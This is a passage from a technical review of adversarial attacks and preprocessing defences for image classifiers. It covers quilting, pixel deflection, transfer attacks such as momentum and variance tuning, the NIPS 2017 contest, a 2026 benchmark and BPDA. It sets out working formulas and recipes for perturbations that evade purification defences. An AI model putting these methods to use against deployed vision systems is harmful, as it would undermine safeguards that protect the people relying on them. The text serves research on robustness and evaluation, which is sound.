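Quilting rebuilds the attacked image from a database of one million 5-by-5-pixel patches from the ImageNet training photographs. It finds the patches most similar to each part of the image and joins them along seams that hide the edges. The result contains no pixels from the attacked image, but the perturbation can still influence the outcome by changing which patches are most similar.

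Guo and colleagues' formula for IGSM does not limit the total change to each pixel. They used ten steps and varied the step size to reach a chosen normalised L2 distance. Without preprocessing, IGSM fooled the network on nearly every image. Averaging over 30 crops gave 40% to 60% accuracy across the four attacks they tried, out of a possible 76%. Total variation minimisation and quilting gave 30% to 40%. Accuracy with quilting hardly fell as the perturbations grew, but quilting severely reduced accuracy on clean images.

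Guo and colleagues recognised that the comparison favoured cropping. The network had been trained on random crops but not on images altered in the other ways, so some of its errors on those images probably came from their unfamiliar appearance rather than from the attack.

### Retraining the network on preprocessed images

They therefore trained new ResNet-50 networks on preprocessed photographs and tested them on the existing adversarial images. The results were much better. At a normalised distance of 0.06 (about 8 grey levels on a mid-grey image), the network trained for quilting scored 65.6% under IGSM and 70.1% on clean images. The best combination averaged predictions over crops, total variation minimisation and quilting, and used a larger network, Inception-v4. It scored 71.5% under IGSM and 75.1% on clean images.

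These results combine the effect of the preprocessing with the effect of changing the network's weights. The attacker had computed the perturbations on the ordinary ResNet-50, but a network with different weights classified the images, and perturbations are often less effective when transferred to another network. In a further experiment, Guo and colleagues gave the attacker the retrained weights but did not reveal the preprocessing. The table shows accuracy at the same distance, with an adversarially trained network for comparison.

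| Defence | No attack | FGSM | IGSM | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping | 65.4% | 49.5% | 43.9% | 41.1% |
| Total variation minimisation | 66.3% | 31.4% | 41.0% | 48.4% |
| Quilting | 69.7% | 39.6% | 33.2% | 30.5% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 80.3% | 69.2% | 5.1% | 22.2% |

Under IGSM, accuracy with quilting was 33.2%, about half the 65.6% measured when the attacker used the ordinary network. Much of the earlier success therefore came from the change of network rather than quilting itself. Bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression did poorly in this experiment.

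The comparison with adversarial training is uneven, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge. The adversarially trained network has no preprocessing to hide, so its attacker knew the entire defence, while the other three attackers knew only part of it. The 5.1% and the 33.2% to 43.9% under IGSM therefore don't show which defence would do better against equally well-informed attackers. The adversarially trained network did have an advantage under FGSM, because its training had used FGSM images.

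### Pixel deflection

Prakash and colleagues wanted to disturb the perturbation while leaving the main object mostly alone. Attacks change pixels all over the image, including the background, so their method concentrates its own changes there. It locates the object with a class activation map, which shows how strongly the features in each part of the picture support a given category:

$$M_c(x,y) = \sum_k w_k^c\, f_k(x,y)$$

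The sum runs over the channels of the network's last convolutional layer. The value f is a channel's output at position (x, y), and w is the weight of that channel for category c. For an attacked image, the most probable category is likely to be wrong, but the true one often remains among the top five. Prakash and colleagues therefore combine the maps of the five most probable categories, giving each map half the weight of the one before, and rescale the result so that its highest value is 1. The method then works as follows:

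1. Pick a pixel at random and look up its map value v.
2. Draw a random number between 0 and 1, and go on to step 3 only if v is smaller. A pixel with v = 0.9 passes 10% of the time, and one with v = 0.1 passes 90% of the time.
3. Replace the pixel with a randomly chosen one from a small square window around it.
4. Repeat these steps, 100 times in the main tests.
5. Smooth the whole image by wavelet denoising.

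A wavelet transform splits the image into a coarse version and several bands of finer detail, each consisting of many coefficients. The denoising step shrinks every detail coefficient w towards zero by a threshold T, and sets it to zero if it is smaller than T:

$$w' = \mathrm{sign}(w)\,\max(0, |w| - T), \qquad T = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma_x}$$

Here σ is the assumed noise level, which Prakash and colleagues set to 0.04, and σₓ measures how much the picture's own coefficients vary within the band. If σₓ is 0.02, the threshold is 0.08 and hardly anything in the band remains. If σₓ is 0.2, the threshold is 0.008 and most of the detail remains. The method thus smooths most heavily where the picture has little detail.

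The tests used 1,000 ImageNet photographs, leaving out those that the network mislabelled before the attack. On ResNet-50, IGSM lowered accuracy to 14.1%, and the full method raised it to 83.7%. The method also raised accuracy from 9.8% to 79.2% on VGG-19 and from 15.5% to 89.7% on Inception-v3. Accuracy on clean images fell by less than 2 percentage points on all three networks.

The normalised L2 distance for ResNet-50 was 0.03, or about 4 grey levels on a mid-grey image. In a test with a distance of 0.09, Prakash and colleagues raised accuracy from 11.1% to only 62.5%. Running the random procedure ten times and taking a majority vote increased accuracy to 72.5%, although voting had made no difference at the smaller distance.

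It is unclear how far past the decision boundary these images were. Prakash and colleagues describe the version of IGSM that stops at the first wrong label, but they based their attacks on CleverHans, which Doldo and colleagues list among the libraries that run every iteration.

### The puzzle of the ten pixels

The contribution of the swapped pixels is hard to explain. Wavelet denoising alone gave 31.2% accuracy under IGSM, and swapping 100 pixels without denoising gave 82.4%. A separate test varied the number of swaps and kept the denoising step:

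| Swapped pixels | Clean images | IGSM |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98.4% | 78.4% |
| 100 | 98.1% | 81.7% |
| 1,000 | 94.7% | 75.2% |
| 10,000 | 80.3% | 71.2% |

In these results, swapping ten pixels, about 0.01% of a 299 by 299 image, raised accuracy by 47 percentage points, and another 90 swaps added only 3 more. If the swaps caused most of the recovery, accuracy should depend much more on their number. Denoising alone changes far more pixels, so it should have achieved more than 31.2% accuracy if the images were so close to the decision boundary that any disturbance restored the correct classification.

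Single pixels may have a disproportionate effect on this network. Averaged over six attacks, Prakash and colleagues got 87.5% accuracy when they replaced each selected pixel with a random neighbour, 72.3% when they used the average of the window and 64.4% when they used its lowest value. The choice of replacement value evidently matters, but it doesn't explain why replacing ten pixels works almost as well as replacing a hundred.

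A simpler possibility is that the two experiments differed in some unreported way. The figures of 31.2% and 78.4% come from separate tables, and accuracy under attack before any defence was 13.8% in the test that varied the number of swaps, compared with 14.1% in the other. That test also didn't include a run with zero swaps, which would have settled the question.

Mustafa and colleagues independently reproduced the finding that pixel deflection restores most labels against an unaware attacker, but not the low figure for denoising alone. On ResNet-50 under IGSM, they got 91.2% with the full method and 71.2% with only wavelet denoising, using the same noise setting of 0.04. Their denoising step apparently changed the images more, since it lowered accuracy on clean images by 7.3 points, compared with 1.3 points in the original tests. They did not repeat the test with ten pixels, and there appears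 to be no published replication of it, so the claim that ten pixels are nearly enough lacks independent support.

### Comparing the defences

Prakash and colleagues compared their method with earlier ones by destruction rate. One of these was feature squeezing, which Xu, Evans and Qi had proposed in 2017. It reduces the number of colour levels and smooths the image, for example by replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. The rates for IGSM were:

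| Preprocessing | Destruction rate |
|---|---|
| Feature squeezing, best combination | 0.644 |
| Cropping, total variation minimisation and quilting | 0.882 |
| Pixel deflection without map or wavelets | 0.880 |
| Pixel deflection with map | 0.912 |
| Pixel deflection with map and wavelets | 0.927 |

This ranking is much less reliable than it looks. The rate for feature squeezing seems to come from only 45 images, since all six distinct IGSM rates listed for its variants are multiples of 1/45. If so, the 95% confidence interval for its rate of 0.644 (29 out of 45) runs from about 50% to 77%.

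The 0.882 figure equals the 67.03% accuracy that Guo and colleagues reported for a retrained ResNet-50, divided by the ordinary network's 76%. The rates for DeepFool and C&W match in the same way, so Prakash and colleagues probably calculated them from the published accuracies without running the defence themselves. That would make the comparison unfair to pixel deflection, which had to restore labels on the same network the attacker had used.

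Even the 0.927 for pixel deflection does not fit the accuracy reported elsewhere in the same paper. If the defence raised accuracy from 14.1% to 83.7% and the images still classified correctly after IGSM kept their labels, the destruction rate would be about 0.81. For the rate to reach 0.927, the defence would have had to make about 70% of those correct labels wrong, which is implausible given that it preserved 98.3% of the labels of clean images. The two figures most likely come from different attacks or different images.

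Mustafa and colleagues provide a better comparison because they tested every defence on the same attacked images. Their own defence applies wavelet denoising and then doubles the image's width and height with a super-resolution network, a neural network trained to add plausible detail when it enlarges a picture. The first two columns of results are for ResNet-50, and "IGSM, range" gives the lowest and highest accuracy over three networks.

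| Preprocessing | Clean | FGSM, ε = 10 | IGSM, range |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 6.1% | 3.4% to 21.6% |
| JPEG compression | 92.8% | 42.9% | 74.8% to 81.3% |
| Quilting and total variation minimisation | 93.1% | 53.3% | 85.4% to 86.5% |
| Random resizing and padding | 92.5% | 48.8% | 87.5% to 90.6% |
| Pixel deflection | 92.7% | 66.8% | 90.9% to 91.3% |
| Denoising and super-resolution | 93.9% | 64.9% | 92.3% to 96.2% |

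All the purpose-built methods did better than JPEG against IGSM, but the differences among them were small. On Inception-v3, pixel deflection beat random resizing by 0.3 points (90.9% to 90.6%), which is within the sampling error for 5,000 images. The methods differed more against FGSM, and all of them restored fewer labels against it than against IGSM.

For quilting and total variation minimisation, these accuracies are far higher than the 30% to 40% that Guo and colleagues measured without retraining, even allowing for their ceiling of 76%. Mustafa and colleagues state that they did not retrain the classifiers either, so their perturbations may have been easier to undo, as their JPEG results also suggest.

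Mustafa and colleagues argue that super-resolution works by moving adversarial images back towards the set of natural images, but another of their tests suggests a more ordinary cause, the change of scale. On a separate set of 1,000 images, they doubled the width and height by nearest-neighbour enlargement, which only copies pixels. This raised Inception-v3's accuracy under IGSM from 10.1% to 86.4%, close to the 89.7% reached with the super-resolution network. Copying pixels removes none of the perturbation, so the recovery must come mainly from the enlargement. Super-resolution had a clearer advantage under FGSM at ε = 10, with 69.8% instead of 52.9%.

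Mustafa and colleagues report 45.9% under IGSM for doubling an image by copying pixels and then halving it again. This figure should be treated with caution, because the two steps should return the original image and so give 10.1%. Their software may have handled the pixel grid differently in each step.

### Minimal and full-size perturbations

The share of images each defence recovers depends heavily on whether the attack looks for the smallest perturbation. In the figures Prakash and colleagues list for feature squeezing, rounding colours to 32 levels restored 95.7% of the images attacked with C&W, which does look for it, but only 2.2% of those attacked with IGSM, which does not. Neighbouring levels are about 8 apart on the 0–255 scale, so the rounding is barely visible.

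Kou and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 by 32 pixels. Random noise restored 91.4% of the labels after DeepFool attacks but 26.5% after IGSM attacks, even though they used stronger noise for IGSM. A defence tested only on DeepFool and C&W can therefore look very effective even if it does nothing more specific than add noise.

Purpose-built preprocessing did better than noise against IGSM on these small images, but not nearly as well as on ImageNet. It also damaged clean images more. Kou and colleagues ran IGSM for 20 steps with a budget of about 8/255. They chose each defence's settings for the best recovery, regardless of the effect on clean images, and took a majority vote over 50 random versions of each image.

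| Dataset and preprocessing | Clean images | Successful IGSM images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, pixel deflection | 75.7% | 51.7% |
| CIFAR-10, random resizing and padding | 79.8% | 56.0% |
| CIFAR-100, pixel deflection | 61.9% | 40.3% |
| CIFAR-100, random resizing and padding | 65.7% | 34.0% |

On CIFAR-10, pixel deflection made the network mislabel about a quarter of the clean images, all of which it had labelled correctly without preprocessing. The method needed 80 swaps per image, or 7.8% of the pixels, compared with about 0.1% on ImageNet. Leaving out the activation map made no significant difference (51.7% without it and 51.6% with it). Kou and colleagues suggest that the map may help more on ImageNet, where the background takes up many more pixels.

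They also replaced the majority vote with a small classifier trained on how the network's output probabilities varied across the 50 versions of each clean image. With pixel deflection on CIFAR-10, the best version of this classifier raised accuracy to 59.4% on the IGSM images and 85.2% on the clean images. The majority vote had therefore discarded useful information about the true category.

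## Tests of perturbations built to survive unknown changes

In most of those tests, the attacker computed the perturbation for a network without preprocessing and did not try to make it survive changes. An attacker who expects a defence or a different network, but doesn't know which one, can try to make the perturbation depend less on the network and pixel grid used to compute it. This attacker can treat a classifier with preprocessing as another unknown classifier, so methods for improving transfer between networks are also methods for surviving preprocessing.

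### Why plain IGSM transfers poorly

In their 2016 study of adversarial training, Kurakin and colleagues measured transfer between four networks at ε = 16. Two were Inception-v3 networks trained from different random starting weights, one was an Inception-v3 with a different activation function, and one was an Inception-v4. The transfer rate is the share of attacked images that also fool the target network, among those the source network labelled correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. The table shows the range over the twelve pairs of different source and target networks.

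| Attack | Transfer rate, top-1 | Transfer rate, top-5 | Top-1 error over all attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 47% to 59% | 36% to 51% | 45% to 55% |
| IGSM | 30% to 46% | 10% to 18% | 40% to 51% |
| Least-likely class | 9% to 15% | 4% to 8% | 27% to 35% |

FGSM's top-1 transfer rate was 10 to 21 percentage points higher than IGSM's, but its error rate over all images was only 1 to 10 points higher. The transfer rate exaggerates the difference because FGSM fools the source network on fewer images, and those images are probably easier to fool any network with. An attacker who alters every image therefore gave up little in top-1 error by using IGSM instead of FGSM. The least-likely-class attack transferred much worse. It fooled the source network on at least 99% of images, but its error rate on the other networks was not far above such networks' usual error rate of roughly 20% on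 clean images.

Raising the perturbation limit, ε, helped transfer more than it helped the attack on the source network. When Kurakin and colleagues raised ε from 8 to 16, the number of images that fooled the source network rose by less than 1%, while the number that also fooled the second network rose by more than 20%. This is one reason most transfer experiments use ε = 16.

Kurakin and colleagues did not test their suggestion that iterative attacks overfit to the source network. Dong, Liao and colleagues found in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) that IGSM's success on other networks gradually fell as they increased the number of steps from one to ten. This is consistent with overfitting, but the size of the perturbation also changes with the number of steps. With ε = 16 and ten steps of 1.6, a pixel value that moves up seven times and down three times ends only 6.4 levels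 from where it started, whereas FGSM would move it by 16. IGSM perturbations are therefore often smaller than FGSM ones with the same ε, which could also make them transfer less well.

### Five changes to one IGSM step

The main variants of IGSM keep its small steps and its clipping. They change only the list of numbers whose signs determine the step.

**Momentum (MI-FGSM).** Dong and colleagues replaced the current gradient with a running total of past gradients:

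$$g_{t+1} = \mu\,g_t + \frac{\nabla_X J(X_t, y)}{\lVert \nabla_X J(X_t, y)\rVert_1}$$

The attack then steps along the sign of g. Dividing each gradient by its L1 norm, the sum of its absolute values, keeps steps with large gradients from dominating g. The decay factor μ sets how much past gradients count. With μ = 0 the method is plain IGSM, and transfer was best at about μ = 1, where all past gradients count equally. Dong and colleagues argue that IGSM gets stuck at peaks of the loss that exist only for the source network, and that a steadier direction carries the attack past them. They also note that steadier steps make the perturbation larger, which could itself improve transfer.

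**Random resizing and padding (DIM).** Some of the researchers who proposed random resizing as a defence later used it in an attack. At each step, the attacker randomly resizes and pads the current image and computes the gradient through that altered copy. Pixel changes that help only at one image size and position tend to cancel out over the steps.

**Smoothing the gradient (TIM).** An attacker who wants a perturbation to survive shifts could average the gradient over many shifted copies of the image. Let T_s shift an image by s pixels, let w_s be the weight of that shift, and ignore the edges. Then

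$$\sum_s w_s\,T_{-s}\,\nabla J(T_s X, y) \;\approx\; \sum_s w_s\,T_{-s}\,\nabla J(X, y) \;=\; W * \nabla J(X, y)$$

The right-hand side is the ordinary gradient blurred with a kernel W, so the attacker needs only one gradient per step instead of dozens. The approximation assumes that the gradient at each pixel position stays about the same when the image shifts slightly. It would fail for a perfectly shift-invariant network, whose gradient would move with the image. Even if this assumption fails, blurring makes the attack more likely to change the values of neighbouring pixels in the same direction. In the earlier linear example, averaging 2 by 2 blocks left a perturbation intact when the signs in each block agreed.

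In the **scaled-copies method (SIM)**, the attacker averages the gradient over several copies of the image with all pixel values divided by 1, 2, 4 and so on. This darkens the copies without changing their size. A network usually still recognises a darker picture, so the copies act as slightly different networks without the attacker needing more networks.

**Variance tuning (VMI-FGSM).** This method corrects the gradient by the difference between the average gradient at random points near the image and the gradient at the image itself:

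$$V(X) = \mathbb{E}_{X'}\bigl[\nabla J(X', y)\bigr] - \nabla J(X, y)$$

Adding V to the gradient at the same image gives the average gradient of the neighbourhood, but in practice the attack uses V from the previous step. The aim is to ignore bumps in the loss that disappear a short distance away.

An invented image of four pixels shows how the versions differ. Its gradient at the current step is (0.4, −0.1, 0.3, 0.2).

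| Version | What the attack takes the sign of | Values | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGSM | The current gradient | 0.4, −0.1, 0.3, 0.2 | + − + + |
| Momentum, μ = 1 | The current gradient plus a running total of (0.1, 0.3, −0.5, 0.1) | 0.5, 0.2, −0.2, 0.3 | + + − + |
| Random resizing | The gradient through a resized copy | −0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 | − + + + |
| Smoothing | The current gradient blurred with weights ¼, ½, ¼ | 0.175, 0.125, 0.175, 0.175 | + + + + |
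| Scaled copies | The average with a darker copy's gradient of (0.2, 0.3, 0.1, −0.4) | 0.3, 0.1, 0.2, −0.1 | + + + − |
| Variance tuning | The average gradient at nearby images | 0.3, −0.2, −0.1, 0.2 | + − − + |

Smoothing changes the direction of only the pixel with the weakest gradient, because its neighbours' gradients outweigh its own. Attackers often combine these methods, most commonly by adding the altered gradient to the momentum method's running total.

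### Momentum and attacks on several networks

Dong and colleagues compared FGSM, IGSM and the momentum version at ε = 16, with ten steps for the iterative attacks. They used 1,000 ImageNet images that all the networks labelled correctly. The table gives success rates for perturbations computed on Inception-v3. The last column covers three networks trained with ensemble adversarial training.

| Attack | Inception-v3 (source) | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | ResNet-152 | Adversarially trained |
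|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3% | 28.2% | 26.2% | 25.3% | 4.8% to 11.3% |
| IGSM | 100% | 22.8% | 19.9% | 16.2% | 4.1% to 7.5% |
| Momentum | 100% | 48.8% | 48.0% | 35.6% | 7.8% to 15.2% |

In all twelve pairs of ordinary networks, the momentum attack succeeded 1.8 to 3.0 times as often as IGSM. FGSM transferred better than IGSM in ten of the pairs, and IGSM did slightly better in the other two, both with Inception-v3 as the target.

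The attacker can also compute one perturbation for several networks at once. Dong and colleagues averaged the networks' raw scores before computing the loss, which worked better than averaging their probabilities or their losses. They then tested the perturbation on a network left out of the group:

| Network left out | FGSM | IGSM | Momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 45.7% | 72.1% | 87.9% |
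| Inception-v4 | 39.9% | 61.0% | 81.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 35.9% | 43.5% | 69.6% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, adversarially trained | 6.4% | 9.9% | 23.3% |

IGSM now transferred better than FGSM in every case. This is good evidence for the overfitting explanation, because iterating should hurt transfer less when the perturbation has to fit several networks instead of one. The size of the perturbation can't explain the reversal, since FGSM still moves every pixel by the full budget. Dong and colleagues compare attacking several networks to training a network on more data, which also improves performance on new cases.

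The last row is only partly a blind test. The group of attacked networks included two others with the same kind of adversarial training as the target, so the attacker had a good idea of what the target was like.

### The NIPS 2017 contest

Researchers who test their own defence also choose the attacks. To avoid this, Google Brain organised a contest at the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference in which separate teams wrote the attacks and the defences. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes the rules and results.

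Teams submitted programs, which the organisers ran on 5,000 secret images. Each attack program received the images in batches of 100 and had 500 seconds to alter each batch. It could change each pixel by at most 4, 8, 12 or 16 grey levels, a limit chosen at random for each batch. The organisers clipped any pixel that exceeded the limit and then gave every altered image to every defence program. No attack could query a defence. There were 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences.

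A defence d scored the share of images it labelled correctly, averaged over the set A of attacks and all N images:

$$\text{score}(d) = \frac{1}{|A|\,N}\sum_{a \in A}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\bigl[d(a(I_k)) = y_k\bigr]$$

The square bracket is 1 if the label is right and 0 otherwise. An untargeted attack's score was the share of images mislabelled, averaged over the defences. Programs that failed on some inputs did not count towards their opponents' scores. The published raw scores imply that 145 attacks and 105 defences counted. After the contest, the organisers also computed each defence's accuracy against the attack that lowered it most.

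| Defence | Place | Average accuracy | Accuracy under its worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained denoiser | 1 | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| Random resizing and an adversarially trained network | 2 | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| Median filtering and adversarially trained networks | 4 | 91.2% | 29.2% |
| Entry with the best worst case | 24 | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| Adversarially trained network alone (baseline) | 56 | 77.3% | 1.9% |

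The winner was the denoiser of Liao and colleagues, a network D that predicts the perturbation and subtracts it. Its training did not try to match the clean image pixel by pixel. It compared the classifier's internal features, or its raw scores, for the cleaned and clean images:

$$\hat{X} = X^{adv} - D(X^{adv}), \qquad L = \lVert f_l(\hat{X}) - f_l(X)\rVert_1$$

Here f_l is the output of the classifier's chosen layer. The team trained the denoiser on 20,000 ImageNet photographs altered by FGSM and IGSM.

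The second-place entry, by Xie and colleagues, randomly resized and padded images before passing them to an Inception-ResNet-v2 that had undergone ensemble adversarial training. The entry scored 0.924, compared with 0.773 for the trained network alone, but it also averaged the predictions over 30 random versions of each image and flipped about half of those versions left to right.

This test also may not have been fully blind. The weights of the adversarially trained network were public, and the teams that came first, second and fourth among the untargeted attacks all included that network among their targets. Many perturbations were therefore computed directly against it, which helps explain the baseline's worst-case result of 1.9%. The attackers who computed those perturbations did not know about the random resizing, so the rise from 0.773 to 0.924 partly repeats the results of earlier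 tests.

Each defence also did worse against its strongest opponent than its average score suggests. The averages include weak entries, as well as targeted attacks, which rarely transferred. An operator can't expect to face an average attacker, and one who picked the most damaging entry would have cut the winning defence's accuracy to 11.8%. Kurakin and colleagues still concluded that practical systems might become reasonably robust against attackers without access. The average scores support that conclusion only if attackers don't choose their method well.

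### Attacks that did well in the contest

The winning untargeted attack was Dong and colleagues' momentum method, run for ten steps against eight networks. It fooled the defences on 78.2% of images on average, compared with 34.6% for FGSM, the best of the organisers' baselines. The contest report includes no figure for untargeted IGSM among the leading entries or baselines.

Sangxia Huang came a close second with 77.7%. His attack ran iterated FGSM against seven networks and computed each gradient through small random distortions of the image, such as rotation, scaling and changes of perspective. It fooled even the most resistant defence on 34.1% of images, the highest worst-case rate of any untargeted attack, compared with 13.6% for the winner. This suggests that random image changes help most against unusual defences, although the two attacks differed in other ways. In Huang's own tests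 at ε = 16/255, the attack fooled an Inception-v4 outside the seven on 91.7% of images, and two unseen adversarially trained networks on 62.8% and 58.1%.

Yerkebulan Berdibekov, whose defence came fourth, tested how much filtering helps. His filter replaced each pixel with the median of a 2 by 2 window. He first attacked seven ordinary networks together, using a version of C&W limited to 16 grey levels. The perturbations fooled an unseen ordinary network, Inception-v4, on 80.6% of images without the filter and 75.6% with it. The filter helped much more when he attacked four adversarially trained networks together. It cut the error of one of those four, an Inception-v3, from 100% to 33.1%. The error rates are all multiples of 1/160, so the tests probably used only 160 images.

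Berdibekov also reports that the best attacks to emerge during the contest used smoothed perturbations, which fooled defences based on smoothing up to 50% to 60% of the time. Smoothing the perturbation is the same idea as blurring the gradient.

Targeted attacks were much weaker. The best one scored 40.2%, and the best baseline, a targeted IGSM with 20 steps, scored 20.0%. The winning team saw no targeted perturbations transfer to other networks and attacked several public networks, so much of its score probably came from defences built on those networks. Huang left random distortions out of his targeted attack because they sharply reduced success even on the networks it attacked. Targeted IGSM against a group of networks was still competitive the next year. Liu, Zhang and Yu (2018), in *CAAD 2018*, describe an entry of this kind that attacked six networks and came fifth in the targeted track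 of a similar contest.

### A comparison under equal conditions in 2026

The contest results and the first tests of each method are old, and the later papers are hard to compare because they use different networks and settings. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, ran more than a hundred attacks in a common framework. For the methods below, they used 1,000 images and computed perturbations on a ResNet-50 with ε = 16/255 and, for the iterative attacks, ten steps of 1.6/255.

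The targets in the table are a convolutional network (Inception-v3), two transformers (ViT and Swin), and three defences that clean the image before classification. The defences are the denoiser that won the 2017 contest, a trained purification network called NRP, and DiffPure, which regenerates the image with a diffusion model. All attacks below the IGSM row include momentum.

| Attack | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin | Denoiser | NRP | DiffPure |
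|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 32.8% | 11.9% | 19.4% | 8.8% | 53.1% | 15.8% |
| IGSM | 17.7% | 7.5% | 15.7% | 5.9% | 42.3% | 8.7% |
| Momentum | 37.4% | 14.5% | 28.1% | 17.9% | 58.5% | 13.3% |
| With random resizing | 57.1% | 27.5% | 45.3% | 42.0% | 58.3% | 19.9% |
| With smoothed gradient | 38.9% | 15.3% | 19.0% | 25.4% | 56.6% | 32.3% |
| With scaled copies | 52.1% | 24.5% | 43.5% | 35.6% | 60.3% | 17.7% |
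| With variance tuning | 57.3% | 31.9% | 53.5% | 47.5% | 61.3% | 22.9% |

The rates count every mislabelled image, including those the target would get wrong without an attack. IGSM's 8.7% against DiffPure may therefore be mostly ordinary errors, since no untargeted attack in the benchmark scored below 8.4% against it.

The 2016 finding that FGSM transfers better than IGSM held on all twelve targets other than the source network, including the transformers. Adding momentum also improved on IGSM everywhere, but the momentum attack was still slightly weaker than FGSM against DiffPure. Random resizing inside the attack roughly doubled the momentum attack's success rate on ViT and more than doubled it on the denoiser, although neither target uses random resizing. The benchmark doesn't show how well these attacks survive the resizing defence or JPEG compression, because it included neither.

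Smoothing the gradient helped mainly against preprocessing. On undefended networks, its success rate was similar to or lower than that of momentum alone (19.0% versus 28.1% on Swin). Against DiffPure, it raised the success rate from 13.3% to 32.3%, the highest in the table. A likely reason is that DiffPure, like blurring, removes fine detail more thoroughly than broad patterns, but Wang and colleagues did not test this.

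The denoiser's results show how much the 2017 ranking depended on the attacks of the time. It still resists FGSM and IGSM, the two attacks used in its training, but fails on nearly half of the images under variance tuning. Its average of 95.3% in the contest is therefore weak evidence of how well it resists newer attacks, even those computed without any knowledge of it.

Computing the perturbation on several networks also helps. When Wang and colleagues used four convolutional networks, the momentum attack's success rate rose from 14.5% to 32.2% on ViT and from 17.9% to 63.0% on the denoiser. The gain against DiffPure was smaller, from 13.3% to 20.6%.

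The choice of attack made little difference against two other defences in the benchmark. An adversarially trained network mislabelled 39.7% to 41.9% of images under the seven attacks in the table, and randomised smoothing, which adds noise to the image, mislabelled 26.2% to 32.5%. Most of these are probably ordinary errors, because plain IGSM gave the lowest figure for both defences and the strongest other attack on each raised the figure by only 2.2 and 6.3 points respectively.

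### Newer attacks and the limits of the comparison

The strongest recent attacks succeed far more often. MEF, which searches for perturbations that still work after the most unfavourable small change to the image, fooled ViT on 68.4% of images, the denoiser on 86.7% and DiffPure on 44.3%. OPS, which accumulates gradients over many combinations of image changes and random perturbations, reached 90.6%, 98.1% and 88.9% against the same three targets. Plain IGSM managed 7.5%, 5.9% and 8.7% with the same source network and ε. If other groups can reproduce the OPS result, an attacker may be able to defeat diffusion-based preprocessing at this ε without knowing about it.

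*Towards more transferable adversarial attack in black-box manner* (2025) also reports success against purification. One of its methods, ScorePGD, used a ViT-B to compute perturbations that fooled a Swin-B behind a purification module on 51.2% of images. Both models are transformers, so this transfer was probably easier than one from the ResNet-50 in the benchmark.

The benchmark compares attacks using the same source network, perturbation budget and images, but not the same amount of computation. IGSM needs one gradient per step, whereas scaled copies, variance tuning and many of the newer methods need several. Wang and colleagues recommend that researchers report how much computation each attack uses. Random resizing as described above uses a single copy per step, so its results are impressive for the amount of computation it needs.

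Newer methods are not always better. In the benchmark, ten of the 21 gradient-based methods listed after variance tuning had a lower average success rate than variance tuning. Wang and colleagues blame unfair comparisons in the original papers, which often left out strong earlier methods. They also warn that some researchers test perturbations with fractional pixel values, which an attacker would lose when saving the image as an ordinary file.

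Targeted transfer has improved since 2017, but most methods still fail against purification. An attack called L2T learns which image changes to combine. With 300 steps on a ResNet-50, it produced the chosen label for 86.8% of images against the denoiser but only 2.9% against DiffPure. Wang and colleagues conclude that targeted attacks are of limited use against defences. OPS is an exception in their own results, succeeding on 70.0% of images against the denoiser and 39.1% against DiffPure.

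## Tests in which the attacker knows the preprocessing

An attacker who knows the preprocessing can compute a perturbation for the preprocessing and the classifier together, as long as the combination gives a useful gradient. By 2018, researchers had two techniques for attacking defences that use rounding, quilting or random resizing, which had seemed to prevent attackers from getting such a gradient. They used these techniques to reduce accuracy to 0% for several of the best-known preprocessing defences.

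### Gradient masking and its warning signs

Athalye and colleagues describe three causes of gradient masking. Operations such as rounding leave no usable gradient, and randomness changes the gradient on each run. Very long computations can make the gradient vanish or explode, which mainly affects purification with generative models.

Masking can also happen by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes networks, trained on voting data, that gave one class a probability of exactly 1 and the other exactly 0. The gradient was then zero at ordinary computer precision, so attacks stalled. A modified version of the difference of logits ratio, the loss used in AutoAttack, solved the problem.

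Athalye and colleagues list five signs that an evaluation may be measuring masked gradients:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- An attacker without access to the model does better than one with full access.
- The attack still fails on some images when the budget is unlimited, although an unlimited attacker could simply replace the photograph.
- Random search (100,000 or more perturbations per image) finds adversarial images where the gradient attack finds none.
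- A much larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.

Thermometer encoding is a defence that rewrites each colour value as a row of ones and zeros. Combined with adversarial training, it reached 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a full-access attack that its developers had designed for it. Perturbations computed on a different network lowered accuracy to 67%, so the full-access attack was not the strongest one available. Athalye and colleagues later lowered accuracy to 30%.

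Xie and colleagues' results for random resizing suggest something similar. When the attacker planned for 21 outcomes, accuracy was 32.8% under one-step FGSM at ε = 10 but 62.9% under the iterative C&W attack. The comparison isn't quite fair, because C&W minimizes the perturbation and so doesn't use the same budget.

### Hiding the gradient leaves the adversarial image in place

Rounding to eight colour levels leaves a gradient of zero almost everywhere, but this does not protect the classifier. Such preprocessing might replace every value from 96 to 127 with the middle of that range.

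If the attacker raises a pixel value of 120 by 16, it becomes 136 and moves into the next range, so the classifier receives a rise of 32. A value of 100 becomes 116 and stays in its range, so the classifier receives no change. If pixel values are spread evenly within the ranges, half of them cross a boundary, and each crossing changes the classifier's input by 32 instead of 16. In the linear model, rounding therefore hides the gradient but leaves the perturbation's total effect on the classifier the same, apart from values near 0 and 255.

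To find such a perturbation, the attacker needs some substitute for the missing gradient. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) runs the real preprocessing g forwards but uses a smooth stand-in on the way back. Most preprocessing is meant to leave the picture looking much the same, so g(x) ≈ x. The simplest stand-in is therefore the identity function, whose derivative is 1. With h for the classifier, this gives

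$$\nabla_x\, h(g(x))\,\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \;\approx\; \nabla_x\, h(x)\,\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

In an IGSM attack, each step becomes

$$X_{N+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{X,\varepsilon}\bigl\{X_N + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\bigl(\nabla J(g(X_N), y)\bigr)\bigr\}$$

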